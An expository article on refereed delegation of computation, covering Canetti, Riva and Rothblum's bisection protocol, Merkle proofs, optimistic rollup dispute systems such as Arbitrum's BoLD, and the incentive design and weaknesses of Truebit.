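# Refereed delegation, fraud proofs and optimistic verification

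## Background: checking a computation you cannot repeat

Refereed delegation lets a party with little computing power get the correct result of a long computation from several servers, none of which it trusts. The weak party acts as referee and accepts the result if all the servers report the same one. If they differ, the referee makes them narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation, then carries out that step itself to see who was wrong. The method works as long as at least one server is honest, and the referee does not have to know which.

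*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) developed refereed delegation for cloud computing, where a customer with a laptop rents somebody else's machines. It has since been used mainly on blockchains, where programs on Ethereum rely on it to decide when to pay out money that belongs to users of other, faster chains. Researchers have also applied it to neural networks, and proposals for having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge have much the same structure.

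### Four ways to check a result

Suppose a client can run only a million steps of computation but needs the result of a program that takes a trillion. A server runs the program for the client and sends back a number. The client can't tell from the number alone how the server got it. The server may have guessed to save electricity, or it may profit from a wrong answer. Computer scientists call this the problem of delegating computation, and Kalai (2018), in *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies*, calls efficient verification one of the most fundamental notions in the field.

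The client could repeat the computation, but that assumes computing power it lacks. Repeating a random sample doesn't help much, because one bad step in a trillion can spoil the result, and a sample of a million steps has a one-in-a-million chance of including it. The client could also hire several servers and accept the majority's answer. This is cheap but assumes that more than half of them are honest, and on an open network one attacker can sign up as a hundred servers. A third option is to demand a validity proof, a cryptographic proof of correctness that a weak client can check quickly. This requires no honest server, only sound cryptography and a server powerful enough to produce the proof. The computing power required has been the main obstacle. Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024), in *Dave*, concede that validity proofs should in theory be the better choice for blockchains,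 but estimate that producing one takes many orders of magnitude more computation than running the program, so that only a supercomputer could prove what a laptop can compute comfortably. Finally, the client can let the servers dispute each other's results. This assumes one honest server and a client able to check the small point to which the dispute is narrowed.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) gives a very small example of that last approach. A client needs the values, at a thousand points, of a function that takes a lot of work to evaluate, such as a laboratory measurement. It asks two servers for all thousand values. If the lists match, both are right, because at least one server is honest. If they don't match, the client picks one point where they differ, makes that measurement itself, and accepts the whole list from the server whose value was correct there.

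A long computation is harder to referee than a list of measurements, because each step builds on the one before. A server that makes an error at step ten will usually be wrong at every later step, so checking a disputed value near the end proves nothing by itself. The referee has to find the first step where the two servers' accounts differ.

### States, hashes and Merkle trees

The referee finds that place by treating the computation as a sequence of states. A state consists of the machine's memory, registers and position in the program at one moment. Starting from a state S_0 that everyone agrees on, a fixed rule called the state transition function turns each state into the next, with S_t = step(S_{t−1}).

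A machine that adds up the whole numbers can store its state as a pair, the last number added and the running total. It starts at (0, 0) and passes through (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 6) and (4, 10). An honest server reports these states, while a dishonest one reports (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 7) and (4, 11). The dishonest server's last step is correct, since 7 plus 4 is 11. But two lists with the same start and different ends must first differ somewhere, and these first differ at the third step. Both servers accept (2, 3) as the state before it, so anyone who can add 3 and 3 can settle the dispute, however long the rest of the computation was.

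This only works if the machine is deterministic, meaning that a given state has exactly one correct successor. If a step could read the clock or draw a random number, two honest servers might reach different results. Real systems take extra steps to ensure determinism. Arbitrum, a platform for blockchains that settle on Ethereum, compiles its state transition function in two forms, according to its glossary. One runs fast on ordinary servers. The other, used in disputes, consists of simple instructions that a contract on Ethereum can check one at a time.

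Real states are also much larger than a pair of numbers, so the servers send hashes of them instead. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits, or 32 bytes. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. A hash function is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output, although such inputs must exist because there are more possible inputs than outputs. A server that has sent the hash of a state is therefore committed to that state, even if it is wrong, because the server can't later produce a different state with the same hash. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the journal version of Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's work, needs no cryptographic assumption beyond collision resistance for its general protocol.

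With a plain hash, the referee would need the machine's entire memory to check that a particular word is in it, because it would have to hash the whole memory again. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing in pairs. With four pieces of data a, b, c and d, the server hashes each piece, then hashes the first two hashes together and the last two together, and finally hashes those two results into a single root. To prove that c is the third piece, the server supplies c and its membership path, which consists of the hash of d and the joint hash of a and b. The referee hashes c, hashes the result together with the hash of d, hashes that together with the joint hash of a and b, and checks that the final result matches the known root.

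The path grows by one hash each time the data doubles, so for 1,048,576 (2^20) leaves it has 20 hashes. If each leaf is a 32-byte word, the memory takes up about 33.5 million bytes and the path takes up 640. If the disputed step changes the word being checked, the referee can compute the new root from the new word and the same 20 hashes, so it can check the step even if it could never hold the whole machine.

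### A smart contract as referee

On a blockchain the referee is a program, whereas the client of 2011 was a person at a computer. A blockchain is a shared ledger, and many independent computers keep identical copies of it. On Ethereum the ledger can hold programs as well as balances. Ethereum's own guide, *Introduction to smart contracts*, defines a smart contract as code and data at a specific address on the chain. A contract can hold money, and no user controls it. People send it transactions, and it runs as programmed. One example in the guide is a contract that holds money for a child and releases it only after a set date.

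What makes a contract trustworthy is repetition. Every computer that fully checks the chain runs every transaction for itself and rejects a block, a batch of transactions, that contains a wrong result. Bribing one operator, or a hundred, doesn't change what the others compute. (The code may still include a way for certain people to replace it, in which case users are trusting those people too.)

This repetition also limits how much a contract can compute. Because everybody has to redo all the work, Ethereum rations it in units of gas. Adding two numbers uses 3 gas. A block, which comes every twelve seconds, has a gas limit of 60 million, up from 30 million before 2025, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol priorities update 2026* (2026). Since the Fusaka upgrade of December 2025, no single transaction may use more than 16.78 million gas. Consensys' *Ethereum accelerated* describes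 this cap as protection against anyone filling a whole block. A transaction that did nothing else could perform at most about 5.6 million additions, which a laptop can do in a few thousandths of a second.

Ethereum's gas limit rises once more than half of the validators, the operators who propose and approve blocks, signal support, as The Block's *Ethereum hits 45 million block gas limit in latest scaling move* explains. Developers postponed a test of a 200-million limit that was due in the autumn of 2026, Chowdhary (2026) reported in *Ethereum Delays Glamsterdam Hoodi Test, Pausing 200M Gas Aim*. The upgrade could wait until 2027 because new gas prices might break thousands of existing contracts, according to Smith (2026) in *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade May Slip Into 2027*. A 200-million limit would make Ethereum a little over three times as powerful, but it would still be a very weak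 computer.

When the client is a contract rather than a person, the servers also have to send every message as a transaction, pay for it, and wait for someone to include it in a block. *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts* adapts Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's framework to use a contract as the referee, with one protocol for two servers and another for any number.

### Rollups and withdrawals

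The long computation these contracts referee is usually the execution of another blockchain. A rollup executes its users' transactions on its own computers, where computation costs less, and publishes the transaction data on Ethereum, its base chain. From time to time it also publishes a claim there about the result. The claim is a state root, a short hash that commits to every balance and contract on the rollup, usually through a Merkle tree.

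A sequencer puts incoming transactions in order and publishes them. A proposer posts a state root on the base chain, and a challenger disputes a root it believes to be wrong. OP Mainnet, a large rollup from the Optimism project, has a single sequencer, but anyone with enough money can propose or challenge, according to the *OP Mainnet* page on L2BEAT, a site that tracks rollups. A proposer there must post a bond of 0.08 ether, Ethereum's currency, and loses it if a challenger defeats the claim. If the sequencer refuses a transaction, the user can force it in through Ethereum, with a delay of up to 12 hours. Arbitrum calls both proposers and challengers "validators", but they are different parties from Ethereum's own validators.

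Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD*, an introduction to its current dispute system, describes how a validator makes a claim. The validator starts from the last confirmed state, applies the agreed state transition function to the transactions that followed, and posts the end state with a bond. In the adding machine example, the last confirmed state is (0, 0) and the claim is (4, 10). Ethereum has no information about whether the claim is right, and Arbitrum's *BoLD economics of disputes* gives this as the reason for allowing people time to object. If nobody objects within the challenge window, which is 6.4 days on Arbitrum One, the contract accepts the state. This is optimistic verification, in which the contract accepts claims by default and checks them only if somebody objects.

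Suppose Alice has 2 ether on a rollup and wants to withdraw it. A contract on Ethereum holds the ether, and her rollup balance is a claim on it. She sends a withdrawal transaction on the rollup, which adds a record to the rollup's state. A proposer then posts a state root that covers the record. Alice gives the contract a membership path from her record to that root, and the contract pays her once it has accepted the root and the waiting period is over.

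Suppose a thief posts a root for an invented state in which the rollup owes him everything in the contract. He built the tree himself, so his membership path will be valid and the withdrawal step can't detect the fraud. If the contract accepts his root, he can withdraw all the money, so everyone's deposits are safe only if somebody disputes the root in time.

### One honest server, safety and liveness

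The one-honest-server assumption is that at least one participating server computes correctly, answers every query and gets its answers to the referee in time. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) assumes at least one honest party, and also that the base chain, which acts as referee, eventually processes every transaction and does so correctly.

Assuming one honest server is weaker than assuming an honest majority, but it still requires more than good intentions. To compute correctly, the server needs the inputs and working software; if every server runs the same faulty program, they will all agree on the same wrong result and no dispute will start. To answer every query, it needs computing power and money for fees and bonds. Nehab and colleagues define an honest player as a quantity of resources rather than a person, since an attacker can win in their model only by exhausting the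 honest side. The server also has to be paying attention. *Looking for Attention* (2025), which proposes surprise tests for the people who are supposed to be watching a rollup, points out that dispute systems presuppose at least one diligent and motivated watcher.

Who is allowed to take part also matters. It is much riskier to assume that there is at least one honest server among three picked by a company than among everyone in the world who owns a computer. Nehab and colleagues borrow a principle from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, that if M out of N participants have to be honest, M should be as small as possible, ideally 1, and N as large as possible.

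The method may not need a server that is honest on principle. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman note that the two servers can also be rivals in a game that only one of them can win, and that protocols of this kind often seem to keep their guarantees when both sides are purely strategic. Part of their evidence is that such protocols already run commercially in settings where telling the truth is profitable. This is encouraging but not a proof, and it assumes that the servers don't collude, since the referee can't rely on two servers that split the proceeds of a false claim.

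Even with an honest server present, a system can fail to provide safety or liveness. Safety means that the referee never accepts a wrong result, and liveness means that it confirms correct results in time. A contract that rejects every state root is safe, but Alice never gets her 2 ether back. If the contract instead accepts every root without checking it, correct results are confirmed immediately, but the thief can empty the contract.

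Longer deadlines protect safety but can delay the result. If the referee waits only an hour for each reply, an attacker who can keep an honest server's transactions off the chain for an hour wins by default, and safety is lost. Alvarez and colleagues suggest planning for about a week of such blocking in total on Ethereum. But if the referee allowed a full week for every reply, a dispute of forty replies could take most of a year, and withdrawals would have to wait until it ended.

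## Refereed delegation: Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's protocol

The idea of having two rivals argue before a weak referee is older than cloud computing. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, call it a refereed game and call the servers provers. One prover, with unlimited computing power, argues that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and the other argues that it is no. The referee exchanges private messages with each prover and then decides. Whichever prover is right follows the rules of the game, while the other can send anything.

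How hard a question the referee can settle depends on the number of rounds, where a round is one exchange of messages with both provers. Feige and Kilian worked this out in *Making Games Short* (1997). As Kol and Raz state the result in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (2014), one round is enough for exactly the problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, with no limit on time. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the input, the referee can settle exactly the problems in EXP, which a computer can solve in exponential time. Chess on boards of any size is an EXP problem, so a referee that plays chess badly could find out who has a forced win on a huge board by questioning two perfect players, as long as the one who is right follows the protocol. For numbers of rounds in between, *Class Description*, an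 online catalogue of complexity classes, lists little beyond trivial bounds.

Halving gives some intuition for why a rival prover is so useful. A computation of 2^n steps is far too long for the referee to repeat, but n rounds of halving are enough to find one disputed step. The hard part is holding the provers to their claims about the intermediate states. Hashes can't do this against a prover with unlimited computing power, which could search for collisions, so Feige and Kilian used algebra and private messages instead.

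Canetti and colleagues assumed that real servers can't find hash collisions, which gave them a much simpler protocol that works for any program. Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, add that hash functions removed the need for private channels between the referee and the servers. This later mattered a great deal on blockchains, where everyone can read every message.

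### The protocol step by step

Canetti and colleagues describe their protocol for a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer. Nehab and Teixeira restate it for a machine with ordinary memory, which is easier to follow. Everyone first agrees on the machine, the program and the input, and therefore on the hash of the starting state. They also agree on a maximum number of steps. The protocol then runs as follows with two servers, A and B.

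1. Each server runs the program and sends the referee the hash of its final state. If the hashes match, the referee accepts the result.
2. If they differ, the referee asks both servers for the hash of the state halfway through the disputed stretch, which at first is the whole run. If the halfway hashes match, the dispute moves to the second half. If they differ, it moves to the first half.
3. The referee repeats this until the disputed stretch is a single step. The servers have now given the same hash for the state before that step and different hashes for the state after it.
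4. The referee asks A for a one-step proof, which contains every word of memory that the step reads or writes, with its membership path. The referee executes the step and computes the hash of the new state. If this is the hash that A gave, A wins. Otherwise B wins.

A server that fails to answer by the deadline loses.

Suppose the adding machine from the earlier example runs for 16 steps. The honest server ends at (16, 136). The dishonest server makes a mistake at step 11, adds correctly from then on, and ends at (16, 137). The referee needs four comparisons to find the mistake. The servers send only hashes, but the table shows the states that were hashed.

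| Compared after step | Honest server | Dishonest server | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | (8, 36) | (8, 36) | 9 to 16 |
| 12 | (12, 78) | (12, 79) | 9 to 12 |
| 10 | (10, 55) | (10, 55) | 11 and 12 |
| 11 | (11, 66) | (11, 67) | 11 |

The referee now executes step 11. It holds the hash that both servers gave for the state after step 10, which is the root of a Merkle tree over the machine's memory. The server it asks supplies the two stored words, 10 and 55, and their membership paths. The referee checks the paths against the root, adds 1 to 10, adds the result to 55, and writes 11 and 66 back into memory. It recomputes the root after each write, and any later path in the same step has to match the new root. The final root matches the honest server's hash.

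Nehab and Teixeira call the list of reads and writes an access log. The referee follows the machine's rules to work out which address should come next, and rejects the log if it lists a different one. Without this check, a dishonest server could supply a genuine word from the wrong part of memory.

The method scales well to long runs. A run of 2^40 steps, about 1.1 trillion, takes 40 comparisons, and doubling its length adds one more. Each server sends 40 hashes of 32 bytes, or 1,280 bytes. If the memory has 2^20 words, the one-step proof adds less than 700 bytes for each word that the step reads or writes.

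Servers can also save rounds by sending more hashes in each. If each server sends 15 evenly spaced hashes per round instead of one, the referee can narrow the dispute to a sixteenth of its length each time. A dispute over 2^40 steps then takes 10 rounds instead of 40, but each server sends 150 hashes instead of 40. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), which describes the Truebit system, uses an adjustable search of this kind. It credits the underlying game to Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, and says that Truebit's designers later discovered it independently.

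### Why the honest server wins

Throughout the search, the servers agree about the state at the beginning of the disputed stretch and disagree about the state at its end. This is true at first because they share a starting state and have reported different final ones. Each comparison keeps it true, because the midpoint becomes the new beginning if the servers agree about it and the new end if they disagree. So when only one step is left, they agree about the state before it and disagree about the state after it.

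Suppose one of the servers is honest. It ran the program, so its hash for the state before the disputed step is correct. The dishonest server gave the same hash and therefore accepted that state. Because the machine is deterministic, the state has exactly one correct successor, which the honest server reported. The dishonest server reported a different one and must be wrong.

The referee needs to ask only one server for a proof, because the honest server wins whichever one it asks. If it asks the honest server, the execution produces the hash that server gave. If it asks the dishonest one, true memory contents produce the honest server's hash, and false contents fail the check against the root.

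The argument assumes nothing about the dishonest server's earlier answers, which need not come from any computation. The search therefore may not find the first error. Suppose the dishonest server would have given (3, 7) as the state after step 3, where the correct state is (3, 6), but gives correct answers for steps 8 and 10. The referee finds agreement at step 8, moves on to the second half and never asks about step 3. The search works even if the servers' accounts agree, diverge, agree again and diverge again, although binary search usually requires sorted data. Any sequence that starts with agreement and ends with disagreement must switch from one to the other somewhere, and halving always finds such a switch. The referee needs only one to learn which server to believe.

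The argument fails if both servers are dishonest, because their agreement on a state no longer guarantees that the state is correct. They can agree on a false state after step 10 and then stage a dispute about step 11. The referee will execute step 11 correctly from that false state and may declare a winner whose final result is wrong.

The protocol relies on collision resistance in two places. First, the referee treats matching hashes as matching states. If the dishonest server could find a second state with the same hash as the correct one, the two servers would seem to agree when they didn't. Second, the referee relies on membership paths when it executes the step. In the example, the running total before step 11 is 55. A dishonest server that could build a valid path for 56 under the same root would get the referee to compute 56 + 11 = 67, the total it claimed. To build that path, it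 would have to find two different inputs with the same hash somewhere between the word and the root. The protocol is therefore sound only against servers with limited computing power, which is a mild assumption with a hash function like SHA-256.

### What a dispute costs

The referee's work grows with the logarithm of the number of steps and the logarithm of the memory size. The servers do more, but Nehab and Teixeira explain how a server can keep its extra work to less than one additional run of the program, plus some hashing. The server saves a copy of the state at the start of the disputed stretch and runs from there to the midpoint. If the dispute moves to the second half, the server continues from the midpoint. Otherwise, it goes back to the saved copy. It therefore runs half of the program, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, which always adds up to less than one full run. A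 server that went back to step 0 for every comparison could run the program almost 40 times in a dispute over 2^40 steps.

The hashing takes more work, because a server that answers a comparison from scratch has to hash its entire memory. For 2^20 words, that takes about 2.1 million hashes per comparison, or about 84 million for forty comparisons.

If the servers agree, there is almost no extra work. In *Specular*, Ye, Misra and colleagues (2022) count this as no additional computational overhead for either side. This is true for each server separately, but a customer who hires two servers still pays for the computation twice, even if both are always honest.

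With more than two servers, the referee can eliminate the dishonest ones by repeating a search. It collects every server's final hash and looks for a step where all the remaining servers agree on the hash before it but at least two differ on the hash after it. It then asks every remaining server for a one-step proof and drops those whose proofs don't lead to the hashes they gave. Each search removes at least one server and never the honest one, so only correct results are left at the end.

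The work grows in proportion to the number of servers. If 100 servers all report different results for a run of 2^40 steps, the referee may need 99 searches of 40 comparisons each, or 3,960 comparisons, which would take 165 days at one hour per comparison. In the other method that Nehab and Teixeira attribute to Canetti and colleagues, each server disputes simultaneously with every server it disagrees with. This saves time, but the honest server would have to handle 99 disputes at once. Neither the delay nor the number of disputes is a problem for a customer who picks three cloud companies. On an open network, though, one person can pose as any number of servers, and later designs use tournaments to keep the honest side's work from growing in proportion to that number.

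### Quin

Canetti and colleagues also built Quin, a prototype that lets a customer delegate ordinary Windows programs compiled for x86, the family of processors in most personal computers. One step of a Turing machine reads and writes a single cell of its tape, whereas an x86 processor has hundreds of kinds of instruction, some of which access several places in memory. The referee therefore needs many more rules to be able to execute any step that might come up.

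The team ran Quin on live cloud servers with several parameter settings. *Refereed delegation of computation* concludes that the protocol was practical, and efficient for both the servers and the client. The result was important in 2011 because general methods for checking a single server's work were too slow for practical use.

The Cartesi Machine is a later system designed specifically for this protocol. It emulates a simple processor deterministically, can run Linux, and can produce the access log for any step. Nehab and Teixeira used it to run a program that calculates what each of 100 households owes from a day of electricity-meter data. The run took about 10.2 billion instructions, or 109 seconds on one processor core. With 34 comparisons, ordinary bisection could narrow a dispute about the run to one instruction.

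### Settling a dispute in one round

Canetti and colleagues also found a protocol that needs only one round and no assumption about hash functions. It is statistically sound, meaning that a dishonest server has only a small chance of deceiving the referee, even with unlimited computing power. According to their journal article, every known one-round protocol for a single server was sound only against servers with limited computing power.

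The protocol works only for computations that can be written as log-space uniform NC circuits. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates between input and output. In an NC circuit, the number of gates is polynomial in the length of the input, but the depth grows only like a power of the logarithm of that length. Such circuits describe computations that split well into parallel parts, such as multiplying matrices. Log-space uniform means that a program with very little memory can generate the circuit's description, so the referee doesn't have to store it.

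The protocol relies on arithmetisation, which turns logic into polynomials. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. Polynomials are useful because two different ones rarely agree. For example, the simplest polynomial that encodes the bits 1 and 0 as its values at z = 0 and z = 1 is 1 − z. If a dishonest server changes the second bit to 1, the polynomial becomes the constant 1, which agrees with 1 − z only at z = 0. Two different polynomials of degree 100 in one variable can agree at no more than 100 points, so if the referee checks a random point from a million, a false polynomial will pass with a probability of at most one in ten thousand.

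Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum had already used this idea in 2008 to check a single server. In their protocol, the server makes a claim about the circuit's output. The client uses randomly chosen points to turn this into a claim about the layer of gates below, and continues layer by layer down to the input, where it can check the claim itself. Each layer takes more messages, so the number of rounds grows with the circuit's depth. Canetti and colleagues combined this approach with Feige and Kilian's techniques for competing provers to reduce the number of rounds to one.

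Kol and Raz independently proved a similar one-round result and then showed that extra rounds reduce communication. For a circuit of size s and depth d, their r-round protocol requires communication of about d^(1/r) times a power of log s. If the circuit is log-space uniform, the same formula applies to the referee's work. For a depth of 4,096, the first factor is 4,096 with one round, 64 with two and 16 with three. With about log d / log log s rounds, it falls to roughly log s, so depth has almost no effect on the communication. The formula assumes that the referee already knows the value of the input's polynomial at one random point. A referee that has the input can compute this value in nearly linear time.

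In principle this covers far more than NC, since log-space uniform circuits of polynomial size can decide every problem solvable in polynomial time. But a long sequential program can turn into a very deep circuit, and then a single round requires a lot of communication. The servers also have to do algebra over the whole circuit, whereas in bisection they mostly run the program. Kol and Raz also assume private channels and provers who don't communicate, and a public blockchain provides neither.

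### When the referee is a contract

Bisection, by contrast, can be run in public, because the referee's questions are determined by the answers so far and a dishonest server gains nothing by predicting them. But Canetti and colleagues designed the protocol for a customer who chooses the servers and can contact them directly, and a contract can do neither.

*Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts* defines a security model for the new arrangement, based on Canetti's universal composability framework. A proof in this framework compares the real protocol with an imaginary, perfectly trustworthy party that takes the input and returns the correct result. The protocol is secure if no outside observer can tell the two apart, whatever other protocols are running at the same time. This suits a contract better than an ordinary security proof, which may consider a protocol only in isolation,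 because a contract shares its blockchain with many others that can interact with it. The paper proves its protocols secure in this model and tests them with a contract on Ethereum.

The 2011 protocol also assumes a fixed group of servers that doesn't collude, as Ye and colleagues point out. A rollup has no such group, which is why it usually relies on open participation and bonds instead. (Whether anybody has a good enough reason to do the checking is a separate problem, and Truebit was an early attempt to solve it.)

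Bisection also requires two honest servers to run exactly the same machine code, because it compares their states step by step. If they used different compilers, their hashes could differ almost from the start even though both had computed the right answer. Ye and colleagues write that rollups such as Arbitrum and Optimism therefore had the contract referee one particular compiled program. The contract enforces whatever that program does, including its bugs.

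In Specular, their own design, the steps in dispute are the instructions of Ethereum's virtual machine. These are the same whichever software a server uses, so servers running different programs can still dispute each other's claims, and only one of the programs has to be correct. Adapting two existing Ethereum programs to the design took changes to 99 lines of code in Geth and 148 in Erigon.

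## Truebit and the problem of paying people to check

A contract that accepts claims by default needs someone to repeat the computation to catch false ones. It can reward a checker who proves an error, but it has no way to verify that a checker who reports no error did the work. If nearly all claims are true, an honest checker pays for computing and usually earns nothing.

Luu, Teutsch, Kulkarni and Saxena called this the verifier's dilemma in 2015, referring to the miners who then produced Ethereum's blocks. Jain, Saxena and colleagues (2016) explain in *How to verify computation with a rational network* that a miner earned money for being the first to add a block, but nothing for checking the transactions in other miners' blocks. Transactions that took a long time to check therefore put careful miners behind in the race. A miner who skipped the check saved time but might build on an invalid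 block and lose the reward if the others rejected it, so the best choice depended on what other miners did. Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues (2018) add in *Arbitrum* that a miner could exploit honest miners by publishing a very slow computation and starting on the next block while they checked it.

### Checking as an inspection game

The same problem arises with one proposer and one checker. Checking a claim costs the checker c, and catching a false one earns it a reward r. The proposer gains G if a false claim goes unchecked and loses its bond B if the checker catches it. Neither earns anything extra from a true claim.

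If the proposer never cheats, the checker saves money by not checking. But once the checker never checks, the proposer does best by cheating, which makes checking worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, the proposer cheats at random and the checker checks at random, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

Suppose a fraction p of claims is false. A check then earns p × r on average and costs c, so the checker is indifferent when p = c/r. If the checker checks a fraction q of claims, a false claim earns the proposer (1 − q) × G − q × B on average. This is zero when q = G/(G + B).

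With c = $1, r = $1,000, G = $1 million and B = $100,000, one claim in 1,000 is false and the checker looks at 10 out of 11, or about 91%. One claim in 11,000 is both false and unchecked, which costs the victims about $91 per claim on average. (The reward is much smaller than the bond because the contract destroys the rest. Otherwise a proposer could challenge its own false claim and get the whole bond back.)

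Oddly, the formulas imply that if the bond rises to $1 million and the reward stays the same, the checker looks at only half of the claims, and one in 2,000 is false and accepted. With a bigger bond, the proposer loses more if a false claim is caught, so less checking is enough to keep the proposer indifferent, while the cheating rate still depends only on c and r. Raising the reward to $10,000 as well reduces successful fraud to one in 20,000 claims.

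Adding checkers doesn't help either. The proposer cares only about whether anybody checks, so the chance that at least one checker looks stays at 91% however many there are. Each one checks less often because the others might do it, and they have to share the reward when several catch the same error. With an equal split, the numbers above give these results:

| Number of checkers | Share of claims each one checks | False claims | Claims that are false and accepted |
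|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 2 | 70% | 1 in 651 | about 1 in 7,200 |
| 10 | 21% | 1 in 426 | about 1 in 4,700 |
| 100 | 2.4% | 1 in 384 | about 1 in 4,200 |

Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, find the same pattern in a richer model, where checkers also lose a deposit if a false claim gets through. With $1 billion at risk, a lone checker looks at 99.9% of claims, but each of twelve looks at only 44%, and the rate of false claims rises almost sixfold. They recommend as few staked checkers as possible, with some spares in case one goes offline. They also expect real systems to be safer than the model, because some people check claims for altruistic reasons or to protect their reputation.

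Felten, who helped found the company behind Arbitrum, had already made the basic point. The forum post *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard* reduces it to an analogy in which a town that pays its police per crime solved will end up with no police.

### How Truebit creates its own errors

Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner designed Truebit to work without assuming that at least one server will be honest. Their 2017 white paper, *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, argues that in a large public system, probably nobody will loyally donate computing power for no reward. They assume instead that everyone is out for profit, and try to make checking profitable.

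Paying people to check would attract people who claim to have checked but haven't. Nobody would check if they were paid only for finding errors and errors were rare. Truebit therefore pays for finding errors and occasionally requires the party doing the computation to submit a wrong answer, so that there are errors to find.

The protocol uses an Ethereum contract as referee. In outline, it works as follows.

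1. A task giver posts a program, a reward, time limits and a minimum deposit. It also pays a tax into a jackpot fund.
2. Solvers who have locked up the deposit offer to do the task, and a lottery picks one of them. The solver has already published the hash of a secret random string.
3. The solver runs the program and publishes the hashes of two answers, one correct and one wrong. The next Ethereum block then supplies a random number, which the solver combines with the secret string. In about one task in a thousand, the result forces an error, and the solver has to put forward the wrong answer. Otherwise it has to put forward the correct one.
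4. Verifiers, who have also locked up deposits, run the program and decide whether to challenge. They publish their decisions in hashed form, so that nobody can copy them, and reveal them after the deadline.
5. If nobody challenges, the solver reveals the secret string to show that there was no forced error, and collects the reward.
6. If somebody challenges and the error was forced, the challengers receive the jackpot and the task giver still gets the correct answer. If it wasn't forced, the solver and a challenger play the verification game, in which bisection leads them to a single step that the contract can check. The loser forfeits its deposit.

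At this one-in-a-thousand rate, the checker in the inspection game was also indifferent about whether to check. With Truebit, a $1 check can therefore pay for itself through a $1,000 jackpot even if no solver ever cheats. Mamageishvili and Felten note that checkers would always check if false claims were slightly more common than in equilibrium, but that no selfish proposer would keep making false claims at a loss. The system's designer would have to make them, and forced errors are one way to do so.

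A philanthropist would start the jackpot fund, and the tax would then keep it going. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated the tax at 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task, so a computation worth $1 would cost the task giver between $6 and $51. The tax has to be high because several verifiers may work on the same task, and they may want extra pay for income that arrives so rarely.

The fund also limits how large a task can be. A check that costs $1,000 needs a jackpot of at least $1 million. Since no jackpot may exceed a third of the fund, the fund must hold at least $3 million.

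### False identities

Splitting the jackpot equally would reward anyone who claimed it under several identities. Suppose an attacker and one honest verifier both find a forced error worth $1,000. The attacker gets $500 with one identity but $900 with nine, although it ran the program only once.

Truebit shrinks the payout as claims multiply. If the full jackpot is J and there are k claims, each claim earns J/2^(k−1). The attacker with one identity still gets $500. With two identities there are three claims worth $250 each, so it again gets $500, and with three it gets only $375. Extra names never increase the attacker's income. (Another passage of the white paper applies the formula to the total payout, which would punish extra names more severely.)

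But they do reduce everyone else's payments. In the example, the honest verifier's payment falls from $500 to $250 and then to $125, and a hundred false claims would reduce it to almost nothing. An attacker who wants the contract to accept a false answer could keep making false claims until the honest verifiers leave, and then submit it.

Teutsch and Reitwießner reply that verifiers should choose their tasks at random, regardless of who has been claiming the jackpots. If the tax supports six verifiers per task and the attacker holds at most a sixth of the deposits, each task has an average of five honest verifiers. The chance that no honest verifier picks a given task is below e^(−5), or about 0.7%. An attacker could still profit on average if a false answer were worth more than about 150 times the deposit, and Truebit cannot measure what a false answer is worth to somebody outside the system.

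Kalodner and colleagues, who were designing a rival system, found a deeper problem with Truebit's payout rule. It discourages extra identities in a single round, but verifiers play many rounds. In their example, checking costs 1 and each of m claims earns 4.5/2^m. Two verifiers would each earn 1.125 and make a small profit, but three would each earn about 0.56 and lose money, so the rule seems to attract exactly two.

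Suppose one player always claims under two names. The player earns 2.25 for a single check, and anyone else who joins makes a loss. Dropping the second name would bring no gain, because a single claim would earn the same 2.25 and encourage a competitor to join in later rounds. The system therefore has only one verifier, though it appears to have two, and that verifier can let false answers through at will. Kalodner and colleagues prove that every payout rule that discourages false identities in a single round has such an equilibrium when players repeat the game.

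They also argue that verifiers won't follow the random strategy, because they earn more by choosing tasks that few others are checking. Truebit hides the current round's choices, but players can still react to past rounds, which is all the example requires. The theorem means that Truebit's incentives can't guarantee that a second party will check the work, though it doesn't show that a real market would settle into this equilibrium.

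### Collusion and the timing of jackpots

A solver could also act as a verifier under another name, but it would lose money by challenging its own unforced error, because challengers receive at most half of the solver's deposit. With a deposit of $10,000, the solver would lose at least $5,000.

Forced errors are different, since the solver always knows about them and can claim the jackpot along with everyone else, as Teutsch and Reitwießner expect it to. This gives solvers a reason to keep forced errors secret, because every additional claim shrinks their own payout. An honest verifier will also usually have to share the jackpot with the solver. A $1,000 jackpot then pays the verifier only $500, so at one forced error per thousand tasks, the jackpot must be $2,000 to cover the cost of a $1 check.

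The scheme works only if verifiers don't know which tasks contain a forced error. After the white paper appeared, Zack Lawrence pointed out that a solver could publish its secret string early. If the string showed that the task had no forced error, verifiers would lose interest, and the solver could submit a false answer unchecked. When a string is leaked early, the revised protocol discards the solver's answers and holds a new lottery for the same task, which again gives verifiers a reason to check it. It also destroys half of the first solver's deposit and gives the other half to whoever reported the leak. Telling only a few verifiers is risky too, because any of them could report it.

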